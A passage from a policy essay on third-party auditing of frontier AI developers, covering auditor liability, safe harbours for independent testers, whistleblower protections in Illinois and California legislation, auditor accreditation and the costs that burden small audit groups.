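which is half the value of the free credits METR used during its six days at OpenAI. A large developer that wanted to hide something important wouldn't find that much of a deterrent. It may worry more about the publicity, or about lawsuits from people who relied on a false statement.

A contract can make a small nonprofit auditor liable for a leaked training method worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but the auditor could never pay that much. The threat of bankruptcy might make its managers more careful about security, but probably also more afraid of upsetting the developer. A liability cap backed by insurance would let the developer recover part of its loss and let the auditor survive an honest mistake.

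No penalty can recover weights once they are copied, as Meta found with LLaMA, and a foreign intelligence service wouldn't have to worry about being sued. Contracts therefore protect weights mainly by requiring precautions, such as keeping the files on the developer's machines.

### Safe harbours and whistleblowers

Researchers who test a model without an invitation have the least protection. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for AI evaluation, a promise not to punish good-faith testing that follows stated rules. The RUSI paper, which cites their work, includes safe harbours and liability waivers among its contract terms.

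A safe harbour for researchers should limit account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Someone other than the developer should decide what counts as good faith, because the developer could otherwise withdraw the protection from researchers whose findings embarrassed it.

Criminals would also try to use a safe harbour by claiming to be researchers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, addresses this by vetting applicants and giving approved security researchers more permissive models for defensive work. The programme covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't help someone who wants to test for deception or biological risks. Vetting can also put copies of researchers' passports at risk if the developer uses an identity-verification company, because thieves have been stealing collections of such documents.

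A developer's promise also binds only the developer. It can't stop a lawsuit from a copyright owner or from a company whose systems a model broke into during a test. Only legislation could protect researchers from those claims, and taking away an innocent victim's right to compensation because the tester meant well would be hard to justify.

Invited auditors already have permission to test, so they need protection more for speaking out than for testing. Under an Illinois Act, employees will have confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections from January 2027. The Act defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition clearly fits a developer's own safety staff, but it doesn't mention people who work for an outside auditor. An embedded evaluator could therefore read the same alarming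 document as an employee and be less sure of protection for reporting it.

Auditors' staff may also need to report their own employer. According to Plural Policy, the earlier draft of California's register bill would have barred audit firms from preventing or punishing certain whistleblowing by their employees. This protection would be worth having, since the scheme with the stolen inspection lists ended when a KPMG partner reported it.

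### Who audits the auditors

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, thinks the White House accord has a large loophole because it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report.

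Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. She discloses this, and her criticism is right on the accord's wording. She also sensibly proposes that auditors disclose commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review.

It is less clear what an accreditor should test for. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI auditors, unlike accountants, mostly lack such standards. The Transparency Coalition says that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that NIST released in 2023 and is now updating. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that tests that reliably measure what assessors want them to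 are still notoriously difficult to build. An accreditor could therefore confirm that an auditor had followed its procedure without knowing whether the procedure would catch a dangerous model.

Desai argues that audits need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls. The Illinois Act seems to allow for this, since an auditor can qualify partly through experience of contracting with specialists in frontier AI safety. An accounting firm could win the contract and hire a few researchers to do the technical evaluation. The quality of the audit might then depend on whether the researchers could state their own conclusions in the report or a partner who had never tested a model could overrule them.

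The accounting profession is already entering AI auditing. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has joined with a company called AIUC to combine a standard examination of security controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Regular retesting is an improvement on a certificate that describes a company on a single date. But a scheme for testing agents doesn't cover everything a frontier audit needs to, such as whether a developer could lose control of a model it uses only internally.

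Certificates did little to keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest or to help Sumsub notice its intruder. An accreditor would learn more by having a second team repeat a sample of each auditor's tests, as colleges did in Gujarat, and could publish how often the results agreed. But auditors would be tempted to obtain its list of planned checks, as KPMG was with the PCAOB's list of planned inspections.

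### Keeping the field open

All these requirements would add to fixed costs, which already burden small groups most. Suppose, for illustration, that registration, a security assessment, insurance and legal advice cost $300,000 a year. That would be less than half a per cent of the $71 million METR raised in six months, but 30% of the budget of a university group with $1 million. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told California's legislators that the audit industry was still developing and audits were costly. Desai likewise warns that smaller developers could find the process too expensive.

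Rules about job changes could also reduce the number of eligible auditors. If California's 12-month rule applied only to individuals, it would keep a recent Anthropic employee off an audit of Anthropic, which seems right. But if it disqualified the whole organisation that hired them, METR might have to choose between hiring people who understand frontier models and auditing the companies they came from.

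Regulators could avoid some of this by matching requirements to the harm the access could do. A student asking a public chatbot about its political views shouldn't need a licence, while a team with a helpful-only model and a biology laboratory should face serious checks. California's ban on unregistered audits makes this urgent, because a broad definition of an audit could cover independent researchers who have never seen anything confidential.

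Developers can also pay for more of the security. If a small audit group works on a developer's premises and machines, as Illinois allows developers to require, it doesn't have to build its own secure network. But it has to trust the developer's equipment and follow the developer's rules, so the contract should guarantee that the group can keep its evidence and publish its disagreements.
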